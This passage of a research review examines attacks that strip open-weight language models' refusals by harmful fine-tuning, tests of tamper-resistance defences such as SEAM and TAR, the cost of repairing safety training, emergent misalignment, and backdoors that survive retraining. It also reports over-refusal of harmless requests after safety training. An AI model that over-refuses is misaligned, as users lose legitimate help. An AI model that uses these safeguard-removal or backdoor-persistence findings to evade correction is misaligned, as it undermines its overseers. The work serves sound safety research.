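−η × |g_h| × |g_o| × cos(g_h, g_o)

where the vertical bars mean length and cos is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. Suppose both lengths are 2 and η is 0.01. If the cosine is 0.5, the ordinary loss falls by 0.02, so the attacker's training slightly improves the model's other abilities. If the cosine is −0.5, the ordinary loss rises by 0.02 instead. SEAM trains the model to make this cosine as negative as possible.

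The complete loss has three parts:

L_unlearn + α × L_refuse + β × cos(g_h, g_o)

The first term makes harmful answers less likely to begin with, so an attacker needs more training steps and damages the model more along the way. The second trains the model to refuse. The third couples the two kinds of learning, and α and β set the balance among the terms. Lowering the cosine requires calculating how the gradients change when the weights change. Doing this exactly is impractical for a large model, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by comparing gradients at two nearby sets of weights.

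They also tested the method with one part removed at a time. Without the coupling term, harmful fine-tuning hardly affected the model's general abilities. Without the refusal training, the model performed close to random guessing even before any harmful fine-tuning.

On Llama-2-7B, SEAM lowered the average score on four general tests only from 51.6% to 50.8%. The protected model also learned ordinary tasks about as well as the original. After fine-tuning, it scored 94.4% on film reviews (94.0% without SEAM) and 17.3% on school mathematics (18.8% without). Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 2,000 sensitive but harmless requests, which might set off the trap by mistake. Its general score rose slightly, and it still refused 98% of unsafe requests in a separate test. By these measures SEAM meets the conditions of stability and trainability.

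To test whether the defence generalised, they built it with seven categories of harm and attacked it with the other seven. In each pair of figures, the first is harmfulness and the second is the general score.

| Strength of attack | Undefended | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% / 51.6% | 3.8% / 50.9% |
| 1 (mildest) | 27.1% / 51.9% | 11.7% / 49.7% |
| 2 | 78.5% / 50.2% | 1.5% / 47.7% |
| 3 | 79.2% / 49.1% | 0.0% / 37.3% |
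| 4 | 79.6% / 48.8% | 0.0% / 33.7% |
| 5 (strongest) | 77.5% / 48.9% | 0.0% / 26.6% |

The general score collapses as the attack gets stronger, as intended. But the mildest attack succeeded by the researchers' own standard. They count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% and its general score exceeds 30%, and this attack left the model with 11.7% harmfulness and a general score of 49.7%. Harmfulness was only slightly over the threshold, and the undefended model did far worse, but the mildest attack also did the least damage to the model.

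The method offers less protection than the name "self-destructive" suggests. Wang and colleagues report that a ruined model is extremely hard to restore, but an attacker doesn't need to restore it. The downloaded file is still intact, so an attacker whose attempt fails loses only the computing it used and can start again with a different approach. Wang and colleagues leave attacks designed specifically to get around the trap to future research.

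### Repeating the tests

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, December 2024) re-examined TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise. RepNoise trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful text resembles random noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

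In their most telling test, Qi and colleagues ran the original attacks on the released models with the original code, repeating each attack five times with different random choices, such as the order of the training examples. The published results fell within the range they found, so the developers had reported them correctly. But in two of the three RepNoise settings, the most successful of the five attack runs left the model about as harmful as one with no defence. For TAR, they repeated three attacks, two of which the developers had reported as failures and one as a partial success that reached about 45% on biosecurity. The most successful run of each exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

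Repetition matters because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If a single run breaks a defence 30% of the time, five runs have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of breaking it at least once. A developer who runs the attack once will probably see the defence hold.

Other small changes had similar effects. Running the same training with different software made attacks on both defences more reliable. One version of TAR scored 25% on the biosecurity questions in their standard format, which suggested it had none of the relevant knowledge. It scored over 45% when the team asked the same questions in a chat and people read the answers, so the model still contained knowledge that the standard test had missed.

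The developers' corrected version no longer had this problem, but it had become worse at harmless biology, often producing gibberish when asked questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model, and 21.1% on programming, compared with 54.7%. It also complied with more harmful requests on unrelated subjects, up from 22% to 32% on one test set and from 4% to 19% on another. The developers had tested this defence's effect on general ability mainly with multiple-choice questions, on which scores fell by only about ten points.

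An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The current version claims resistance to hundreds of steps, and its acknowledgements thank several members of Qi's team for discussions.

### Defences on TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues tested more defences and searched harder for ways to break them. For each model and each kind of tampering on their benchmark, TamperBench, they tried 40 versions of the attack and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's utility by no more than 10%. Twenty-one models had worst-case scores above 0.74 out of 1, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences.

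TAR did best of the five, lowering the worst-case score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But the defended model's accuracy on the utility test was only 18% before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that difference came from answers that weren't in the requested form, and the rest came from wrong answers.

The 10% limit is meant to exclude models too impaired to be much use for harm, such as the Qwen model whose accuracy fell to 18%, but the TAR model starts at 18%. Its score of 0.76 may therefore overstate the help an attacker would get, unless tampering also restored some of its abilities. But a defence that works by making the model this weak also makes it less useful to ordinary users.

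The team also made 21 defended models of its own by applying seven defences to each of three models with 8 billion parameters. None withstood all the attacks while keeping its abilities. With four of the defences, average harmfulness after malicious tampering stayed within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the three models. Two other defences cut the Llama models' accuracy on the utility test from about 40% to between 7% and 9%, and harmfulness after tampering still averaged 0.70 or more. TAR lowered harmfulness after tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

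### Why resistance wears off

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues argued in *A Few Steps Further* (May 2026) that these failures have a more general cause than faults in particular methods. They reviewed fifteen defences and sorted them into two strategies. Anchoring defences, such as TAR, try to prevent a model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction defences, such as SEAM, let it learn the behaviour but make its abilities collapse.

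Each defence prepares a model for a limited version of the attacker. Some keep the model safe under any small change to its weights or internal activity, up to a fixed size. Others remove harmful information from the model's internal activity before release, train the model against a short simulated attack, or make harmful training damage the model. Nothing maintains these properties after release, and every step of harmful training changes the weights the defence was built for. SEAM's gradients, for example, point in opposite directions at the released weights, but they change as the weights change.

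A stronger defence may only delay the attacker. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model keeps refusing as long as its weights stay within a distance of 1 from their starting point, and that each step of harmful fine-tuning moves them 0.002 in the same direction. The weights reach that limit after 500 steps, and doubling the distance to 2 adds only another 500. The attacker can choose how long to train after the developer has fixed the distance and released the model.

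To test this, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each defended model on harmful examples at three attack strengths, for a total of 72 runs. They ran each attack for about 3,400 steps without adapting it to the defence, and measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points.

Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs. The average rise was 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, but rises ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, and the smallest hardly amount to failure. The result was clearest for Llama-3.1-8B under the strongest attack, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose over roughly the same stretch of training as it did without a defence, so the defences often caused little delay.

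VAA, a defence from 2025, came closest to withstanding attack. It trains refusals under small changes to the weights and concentrates on the examples the model handles worst. On the Zephyr model, harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every attack strength. However, the defended model's general ability was 0.425 at release, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one, and fell to 0.378 after the strongest attack. On Qwen3-8B with the same defence, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. An attacker would have gained little from that model, which is the result self-destruction defences aim for, although VAA is an anchoring defence.

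Each run used a single random seed, and Qi and colleagues show how much the choice of seed can matter. Using only one probably makes the defences look better than they are, since repeated attacks could only have raised the worst result. The team classified TAR and SEAM but didn't test either, so the prediction that SEAM's coupling will wear off is untested.

### Claimed and tested resistance

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap across the field. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Outside testers have found that the best defences last for several hundred training steps, and that those that last longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

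The two figures use different units, examples and training steps. A step usually covers several examples, so at eight per step, 10,000 examples amount to 1,250 steps. That is more than several hundred, but not enormously more. Hossain and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the paper, give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look several times larger. For TAR, both figures are in steps, with its developers originally claiming 5,000 and Qi and colleagues recovering most of the knowledge within 1,000.

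Counting training steps is also an incomplete test of a defence, because some defences fail against changes that need no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports this for a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard.

### A limit on slowing the attacker

Some defences try to slow harmful training. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) proves that an attacker who adapts to such a defence can efficiently undo it.

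In the curved valley from the discussion of refusals, if x is the distance from the bottom and λ is the curvature, a training step of size η multiplies x by (1 − ηλ). When η is larger than 2/λ, each step overshoots the bottom and x grows. One sharply curved direction therefore forces the attacker to take small steps in every direction. If a defender raises the largest λ from 1 to 10,000, the largest stable step becomes 10,000 times smaller, and progress along the gently curved directions slows by the same factor.

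A defender can create such steepness by changing the weight matrices so that they stretch some inputs enormously. According to the theorems, only the weight matrices offer unlimited control over steepness, but the attacker has downloaded them and can change them back. The paper puts an upper limit on the effort this takes. That effort can still be large, so the defence can slow an attacker down, but it offers only a limited guarantee.

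The proof covers only defences that work by slowing convergence, so it doesn't show that tamper resistance is impossible. Its cost limit also assumes a particular method of slowing convergence, because the researchers know of no other. The proof doesn't rule out a defence that lets harmful training proceed at normal speed but ruins the model, or one where the developer filters the pre-training data so the model never learns the dangerous material.

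### Whether a higher cost is worth having

Defenders can accept much of this and reply that they never promised prevention. Henderson and colleagues presented self-destructing models as one layer among several, useful mainly once licences and access controls have failed, and warned against relying on them too much. Qi and colleagues similarly point to safes, which a laboratory may certify to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it states the tools and the time, even though the safe can still be broken into. A defence for open weights could have a similar rating, provided the stated limits hold up in repeated tests.

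The difficulty is that retraining costs almost nothing to begin with. Retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 cost less than $0.20, so even a hundredfold increase would leave the cost under $20. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They think it is unclear whether any achievable resistance, or the need to collect harmful examples, would be a meaningful barrier.

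A defence may also fail once one person overcomes it, because that person can publish the retrained model for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Making retraining harder deters a lone attacker with few resources and little skill only until someone more capable shares a retrained copy, or until another open model of similar ability is available without the defence.

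The case for making models hard to retrain for harm is stronger where the person doing the training isn't trying to cause harm, or can't train freely. After benign fine-tuning, one of the defended Llama models that Hossain and colleagues tested had an average harmfulness score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 without the defence. They also tried a much milder attack, with less training and only a small share of harmful examples, and tuned a defence called Booster to resist it. Harmfulness after this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama base model. Against the full-strength attack, every version they tuned still scored at least 0.82. A defence like this could be useful to a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own computers because, unlike the developer of an open-weight model, it can limit how much training each customer does.

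## Comparing the cost of breaking and repairing safety training

The four views differ first on how much effort it takes to break a model's refusals and to repair them. If fine-tuning is symmetrical, both should take about the same effort. If models are elastic, repair should take more than breaking. If refusal is shallow, both should take little. People who build tamper-resistant models hope to make breaking refusals difficult.

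Published figures can support the claim that breaking safety training takes less data than repairing it, or the reverse. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues compromised some models with as few as 13 harmful examples, then partly repaired compromised models with sets of 500 and 950 safety examples. By that count, repair takes at least 38 times as many examples as breaking. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. About 120 examples of secure code, a fiftieth as many, stopped nearly all of the malicious answers.

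Neither ratio means much, because each compares a small amount of data that worked in one direction with an amount that the researchers didn't try to minimize in the other. Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest effective dataset only when breaking models, and the OpenAI team kept its harmful datasets at 6,000 examples.

### What "as hard" can mean

Whether breaking or repairing safety training takes more effort can depend on the measure. The number of examples is a natural measure if collecting them is the main work, but a model can train on the same example many times. Suppose breaking a model's safety training takes 20 examples, each used 20 times, and repairing it takes 100 examples, each used once. Repair needs five times as many examples, but breaking involves four times as much training (400 responses against 100). If the harmful answers average 300 tokens and the refusals 30,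 breaking processes 120,000 response tokens and repair only 3,000.

The number of examples used can be unclear even within a single study. The OpenAI team's repair took 35 training steps with four examples each, or 140 in total, but the figure is 120 in the text and 200 in a summary table.

The cost of fine-tuning depends mostly on the amount of text and the provider's prices. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports paying OpenAI $17.42 and $37.95 to fine-tune GPT-4o mini once on each of two harmless general-purpose datasets. That is about 90 to 190 times the $0.20 cost of removing GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards, mainly because there was more data. A full comparison would also include the time people spend on the examples. A stock refusal takes seconds to write, and a careful one that offers an alternative takes longer. A harmful answer has to be correct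 to be useful.

Two models with the same attack success rate can also differ in which harmful requests they answer. One may answer half of the requests on every subject, while the other answers all those about fraud and refuses the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that three models with different weaknesses ended up with nearly the same ones after effective harmful fine-tuning. The models still did fairly well on legal and health questions. Repaired models also resembled one another, and the pattern they shared depended on the repair data. The choice of examples seems to determine which behaviours change, both in breaking safety training and in repairing it.

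Any loss of general ability is a cost as well.

### Breaking and repairing the same models

Zhang and colleagues studied four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and six fine-tuning methods, four supervised and two based on preferences. Their harmful dataset had 390 requests in 13 categories, and each request came with an unsafe answer and a refusal. They tested the models on 1,900 other requests and judged each response using the votes of three automated judges. The table shows attack success rates before and after harmful fine-tuning.

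| Model | Before | Least effective method | Most effective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 35% | 41% | 76% |
| Mistral | 53% | 56% | 78% |
| GLM-4 | 25% | 34% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 | 2% | 2% | 80% |

Gemma 2 appears either highly resistant or not resistant at all, depending on the method. Five of the six methods left its rate of unsafe answers at 23% or below. The other three models were much less safe to begin with, especially Mistral, which already gave unsafe answers to more than half the requests. The 13-example result comes from one method, with one example per category, and did not hold for Gemma 2. *RefusalGuard* (2026) similarly reports that ten harmful examples caused widespread failures in undefended models.

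Harmful fine-tuning did little damage to general ability. Average accuracy on four standard tests was 74.7% before and between 68.5% and 75.7% after, and some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format.

Repair went less smoothly. In tests on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, it was usually partial. DPO generally restored the most safety but often made Llama somewhat less capable. In the worst case, a supervised repair lowered a Llama model's average accuracy from 77.5% to 55.8%. That model had comparatively little safety to restore, since the harmful fine-tuning had raised its attack success rate only from 35% to 52%.

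Some repairs even made Gemma 2 less safe when earlier harmful fine-tuning had failed to compromise it. The repair data may explain this. Each example paired two responses, and the preferred one only had to be more benign than the other, so it wasn't necessarily a refusal. A strict model that learns to imitate such responses may start answering requests it used to decline.

Zhang and colleagues describe an asymmetry between attack and defence, but they didn't use comparable data for the two. The attack dataset contrasted plainly unsafe answers with stock refusals. The defence datasets were larger, covered different categories and contained subtler contrasts. The team suggests that these differences explain why different methods worked best for attack and defence.

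In a further experiment that allows a fairer comparison, the team used the same preference method to break and repair Llama 3.1 five times in a row. With the 950 repair examples, repair worked well at first, but both harmful fine-tuning and repair had less effect each round. With the 500 examples, the first repair lowered attack success only from 74% to 63%. In later rounds the rate settled at about 77% and neither kind of training changed it much, which hurt only the defender.

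The researchers also tried repairing the model with the 390 harmful training requests, swapping the preferred and rejected responses. This worked better than either of the other datasets, which suggests that much of the attacker's apparent advantage came from the data. Attack and repair still didn't cancel each other out. Over the five rounds, both became less effective before levelling off, and the model's general ability declined modestly. Zhang and colleagues call the process irreversible, but it doesn't give the attacker an advantage, because attacks weakened as well as repairs.

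The experiment tested one model with one method, and every sequence began by breaking the refusal training that the developer had given the model, so it can't show what would happen to a model that had first learned to comply.

### Repair with the original weights

Repair is much more effective for someone who still has the original model. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, made 125 fine-tuned models by training five chat models on five ordinary tasks, mixing in zero to 1,500 harmful examples. They then restored a small share of each model's original weights to bring its internal activity on harmful prompts closer to the original model's. On average, the share of harmful questions the models answered fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, and their performance on the tasks fell by 2.9%.

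In a harsher test, the team fine-tuned the five models on 100 harmful examples and nothing else. The average harmful rate on one test set rose from about 10% to 69%. Repair lowered it to 1.3%, so the repaired models were safer than the originals. Mistral answered 35.5% of the harmful questions as released and 1.8% after repair.

The repaired Gemma model might start refusing harmless requests, because its internal activity on harmless prompts resembled its activity on harmful ones more closely than before (a cosine similarity of 0.97, up from 0.81). The team's tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge wouldn't necessarily reveal such refusals.

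The repair used 256 harmful prompts, with no need for written answers, and cutting the number to 16 made little difference. It therefore took fewer examples than the damage. But much of its effect came from the original weights. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a damaged model on ordinary refusals instead, the rate of harmful responses fell less. Anyone who has the original weights can also restore every refusal at once by discarding the fine-tuned copy, so repair takes effort only if they want to keep the skills that the fine-tuning added.

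### What a successful repair can miss

The OpenAI team's experiment concerned emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on secure code suppressed the broad misbehaviour. The same amount of training on correct health advice suppressed it almost completely, leaving a misalignment rate of 0.5%, but the model repaired this way remained more likely to write insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The team limits its claim of easy repair to emergent misalignment, which is not the same as a loss of refusals.

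In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) searched more thoroughly for misalignment that remains after such a repair. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer in a format that resembled the insecure code, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, which the researchers put at ten times the rate without that request. The original model's rate was zero.

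A rate of 0.41% is about one answer in 240, and most of these answers came from two of the eight questions, so the repair still had a large effect. But the number of repair examples needed depends on the test. About 120 may be enough for standard questions, while even 10,000 were not enough for prompts that resemble the bad training data.

Deliberately planted behaviour can be harder to remove. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that some behaviours tied to a trigger, such as a particular phrase, survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial prompts. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, cite that result and add that the adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better. The difficulty probably comes more from the repair data than from the behaviour itself. If the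 data never contains the trigger, the model never shows the behaviour that training is supposed to correct.

Huang, Puri and colleagues then tested a remedy for defenders who don't know the trigger. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to respond to a second trigger of their own choosing, then to ignore it. Across 115 experiments, the first step alone removed about 56% of the original planted behaviours, and the second removed almost all the rest. The 2024 finding therefore does not always hold, though some models still showed internal traces of the original trigger after they stopped acting on it.

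### One general rule or a boundary

One argument for a real asymmetry is that a model has more to learn when it is trained to refuse appropriately than when its refusals are removed. Someone removing refusals only needs the model to answer everything. A developer needs it to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones, so the model has to learn to tell them apart.

Small errors in telling harmful requests from harmless ones add up, because harmless requests are far more common. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, and a model refuses 95% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. It refuses about 59 requests, of which about 50 are harmless, so roughly five in six refusals are mistakes. Someone who wants a model to answer everything avoids this problem, because the model doesn't have to tell the two kinds of request apart.

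Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured the drawbacks of safety training that ignores the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. They fine-tuned two Llama models on about 1,200 harmful requests that the models sometimes answered, each paired with a safe response the model itself had produced. In another version, they added an equal number of harmless requests worded like attempts to get round refusals, paired with helpful answers.

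| Model and training | Attack success | Refusal of harmless lookalikes | Refusal of plain harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, as released | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| 8B, safety examples only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| 8B, with harmless lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| 3B, as released | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| 3B, safety examples only | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| 3B, with harmless lookalikes | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |

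Adding the lookalikes doubled the number of examples and reduced the safety gain. Both models still refused far more harmless requests than before. The safety examples caused this increase, rather than fine-tuning itself, since training on the same number of ordinary harmless requests raised refusal of the lookalikes by only 3 to 10 percentage points.

Other researchers have seen the same spillover. In one comparison in *C-ΔΘ* (2026), training on about 700 refusals for a single category of harm made models refuse well beyond that category. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports that two models learned to refuse more than 90% of harmful requests but also rejected over 20% of requests that only looked toxic, and that this over-refusal appeared early in training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the training teaches a model to associate refusal with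 every cue in a harmful request, including harmless phrases. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes the causes as still not well understood.

If anything, refusal spreads too easily, so these results don't show that refusing is harder to teach than complying. "Refuse everything" is as simple a rule as "answer everything", and a few hundred examples push a model a long way towards it. Precise behaviour is harder to teach, including for a malicious person who needs it. A model that behaves normally except when it sees a secret trigger also has to learn a boundary, but an easy one, because the trigger is a clear signal. Harmfulness has no such signal. The harmless question "How do I kill a process on my computer?" contains an alarming word, while the more suspicious "How do I get into my neighbour's account?" contains none.

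Developers also do not have to get the boundary between harmful and harmless requests right in one attempt. *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) describes a way to correct models that already refuse too much, by fine-tuning them so that their internal activity moves away from refusal on harmless requests and towards it on harmful ones. Over-refusal therefore makes good safety training harder, but models can still learn the boundary.

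### Who trains last

A second argument is that the relative difficulty of breaking and repairing safety training hardly matters. Fine-tuning changes whatever the model did before, so its behavior depends largely on who can train it last.

Suppose it takes 100 examples to make a refusing model comply and 100 to make a complying model refuse. A developer trains a model to refuse and releases the weights. A user downloads them and fine-tunes the model on 100 examples to make it comply. Another 100 examples would reverse this, but the developer has no access to the user's copy.

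Now suppose the company keeps the weights and offers fine-tuning as a service. A customer submits 100 harmful examples and the model begins to comply. Before letting the customer use it, the company trains it on 100 refusals. The costs are the same as before, but this time the model ends up refusing. Changing the costs makes surprisingly little difference:

| Examples to break | Examples to repair | Downloaded model | Hosted model |
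|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | Complies | Refuses |
| 100 | 1,000 | Complies | Refuses, if the company pays for 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | Complies, if the user pays for 1,000 | Refuses |

If training on 100 examples costs $1, a company with 1,000 malicious customers would pay $1,000 for repairs in the first case and $10,000 in the second. A large company could afford either. In the third case, breaking the downloaded model costs $10 instead of $1, which would deter few people. Regardless of the cost of repair, a downloaded model is safe from a determined user only if breaking it costs more than that user can or will spend.

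A company that hosts the model has other advantages. It can start each customer's model from the original weights, so the degradation that Zhang and colleagues saw over repeated rounds need not build up. It has the weights that made Yang and colleagues' repairs so effective. Because it knows what the customer trained on, it could also write test prompts that resemble that data, and Dubiński and colleagues found the remaining misbehaviour on prompts like these. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found signs in GPT-4o mini's training logs that OpenAI runs a safety evaluation on fine-tuned models.

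Screening the data before training is not enough. Yang and colleagues tried five filters on 1,500 harmful examples, and the best one missed 392. When mixed into ordinary training data, those 392 examples raised the rate of harmful responses to between 26% and 51% in three of the five models. Repairing the model after training undoes some of the damage from examples the filter misses, provided the company does not then hand over the weights.

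Repair can still help after a model has been downloaded. Yang and colleagues also consider a well-meaning business that downloads a model, fine-tunes it and offers it to the public. The fine-tuning may weaken the model's refusals by accident, but the business can repair them before anyone else uses it. Customers can send prompts but can't retrain the model, so the last party to train it is the business, which wants the refusals to work.

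### An experiment that would settle the cost question

Whoever trains a model last determines whether it refuses or complies, but one direction may still take more training than the other. Kumar's matched test was too small to settle this. A better experiment would start with a base model that had learned to follow instructions and give it just enough safety training to refuse about half of harmful requests. Researchers would then train one copy until it refused 90% of them and another until it answered 90%, reverse the training for each, and record how much training each needed to get back to 50%. Both copies would have to move the same distance, in percentage points or log-odds, to return to the same starting point. Further reversals would show whether the amount of training needed changes with repetition.

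A matched experiment would use the same requests in both directions, with refusals and answers of similar length and quality, in sets ranging from 10 to 1,000 examples. Researchers would make the same number of attempts to find good settings for each direction, repeat every run with different random seeds, and report examples, steps, tokens and money separately. They would also need a rule for excluding models that training had ruined. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* stops training when harmfulness passes 60% or when the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubles. Researchers could apply the same perplexity limit in both directions.

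To keep breadth equal, the experiment would need four targets: answer everything, refuse everything, answer only one otherwise forbidden category, and refuse only one category. Comparing the first two would test whether simple rules are equally hard to train in both directions, and comparing the last two would test the same for boundaries between categories. The test requests should include categories left out of training, as well as harmless requests with alarming wording. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) points to two collections of such harmless requests, XSTest and OR-Bench, and measures unnecessary refusals and harmful answers together.

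If symmetry holds, the targets in each pair should take similar effort to reach. If elasticity holds, the copy trained to refuse should reach 50% sooner, and its lead should grow with the amount of pre-training. If refusal is a shallow connection that survives damage, a model that has lost its refusals should relearn them from far fewer examples than a model that never had any. Adding a tamper-resistant version of the refusing copy would show, by the same measures, how much harder the defence makes it to remove the refusals.

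The researchers could first run the whole experiment on a harmless subject without creating a dangerous model. They could teach one copy of a model to decline questions about cooking and another to answer them. If both kinds of training took equal effort for cooking but not for harmful requests, the difference would have to come from something about harm or how pre-training text treats it, since refusing would be the same in both cases.

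## Declining to answer versus not knowing the answer

A model trained to decline questions about cooking still has everything it learned from recipes during pre-training, so fine-tuning it to answer again only has to change whether it responds. If the model had never seen a recipe, the fine-tuning data would have to include recipes too. Most experiments on breaking and repairing refusals use models that already have the knowledge, so they provide little evidence about how hard it would be to teach a model that lacks it.

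Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between suppressing a capability and removing it. Refusal training mostly suppresses capabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, similarly describes safety fine-tuning as often acting like a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

### Why a habit takes fewer examples than a subject

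The ten harmful examples that Qi and colleagues used in 2023 could do little more than get the models to give answers they had already learned. Suppose a subject consists of 10,000 separate facts, and a model has learned them all but refuses to discuss them. Ten examples of answering may make all 10,000 available. If the model has learned none of them, ten examples teach it roughly ten facts, and the attacker has to find the other 9,990. Real facts are connected, so a capable model could infer some of the rest, but the difference would still be large.

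This difference can favour the defender. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the pre-training data once, before release. Anyone who wants to teach the model that material later must find it, judge whether it is correct and pay for the training. People with enough expertise to do that may need the model's help least. The advantage comes from the developer's control over pre-training, though, and doesn't make refusal easier to teach than compliance.

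### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure how much dangerous ability a model's refusals are holding back. They estimate what they call effective dangerous capability as

accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on a hazardous subject that the model gets right, and compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers. The safety gap is how much the product of accuracy and compliance changes when the model loses its safeguards. The accuracy questions are harmless in themselves, and the researchers read the model's answer from the probabilities it gives to the four options, so they can measure its knowledge even if it would refuse to answer.

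In tests of Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, accuracy on biology questions rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Compliance was typically below 5% before the removal and as high as 95% afterward. The table uses these two compliance figures for both the smallest and the largest model.

| | 1 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
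|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| With safeguards (× 0.05) | 0.028 | 0.043 |
| Without safeguards (× 0.95) | 0.523 | 0.808 |
| Safety gap | 0.495 | 0.765 |

With safeguards in place, the two models look almost equally harmless. A developer who tested only the refusing versions would miss most of the difference between them.

The formula probably understates how fast the gap grows. Guessing among four options gives an accuracy of 25%, so a model that answered 95% of requests by guessing would still score 0.24. After a standard correction for guessing, accuracy is about 40% for the smaller model and 80% for the larger one, and the gap doubles from 0.36 for the smaller to 0.72 for the larger. The formula also doesn't account for the smaller models losing more of their general quality when fine-tuning removed their safeguards.

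Multiplying the two scores also assumes that they are unrelated. If a model complied mainly with requests it couldn't answer well, the product would overstate the danger. This is one reason Dombrowski and colleagues call their measure a proxy. They found the same growth with size in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, but tested only these two families.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the larger one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagine an attacker who has technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, then to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

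Removing the refusals was the easy part. Refusal rates fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its performance on general tests such as graduate-level science questions. The released model had scored zero on one set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused them all, but after training it outscored human experts.

Adding ability was harder than removing refusals. The model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. In OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat the company's closed o3 model by one point on one test and did worse on the others. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of its improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to web browsing. The original model hadn't refused any of the cybersecurity test questions, so removing refusals couldn't raise its scores there, and the gains from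 further training were within the margin of error.

The comparison with o3 was less favourable in outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. The retrained model did about as well as o3 on average, and it scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, the strongest open model in that comparison, even when R1 could browse the web. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models, and went ahead with the release.

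The study may not have found the worst case. Its biology data was limited, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that restoring the hazardous documents they had filtered out of pre-training might have made the model more capable of harm. They also didn't retrain the other open models they used for comparison. A determined attacker could make those models stronger than they appear in the study, so the comparison would exaggerate how much gpt-oss added.

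OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biology data in pre-training. Even so, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had the full amount, so the reduction made no clear difference. Halving the data on a subject still leaves most of its facts somewhere in the training data, so this result is only weak evidence about the effect of removing a subject thoroughly.

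### The open models released since

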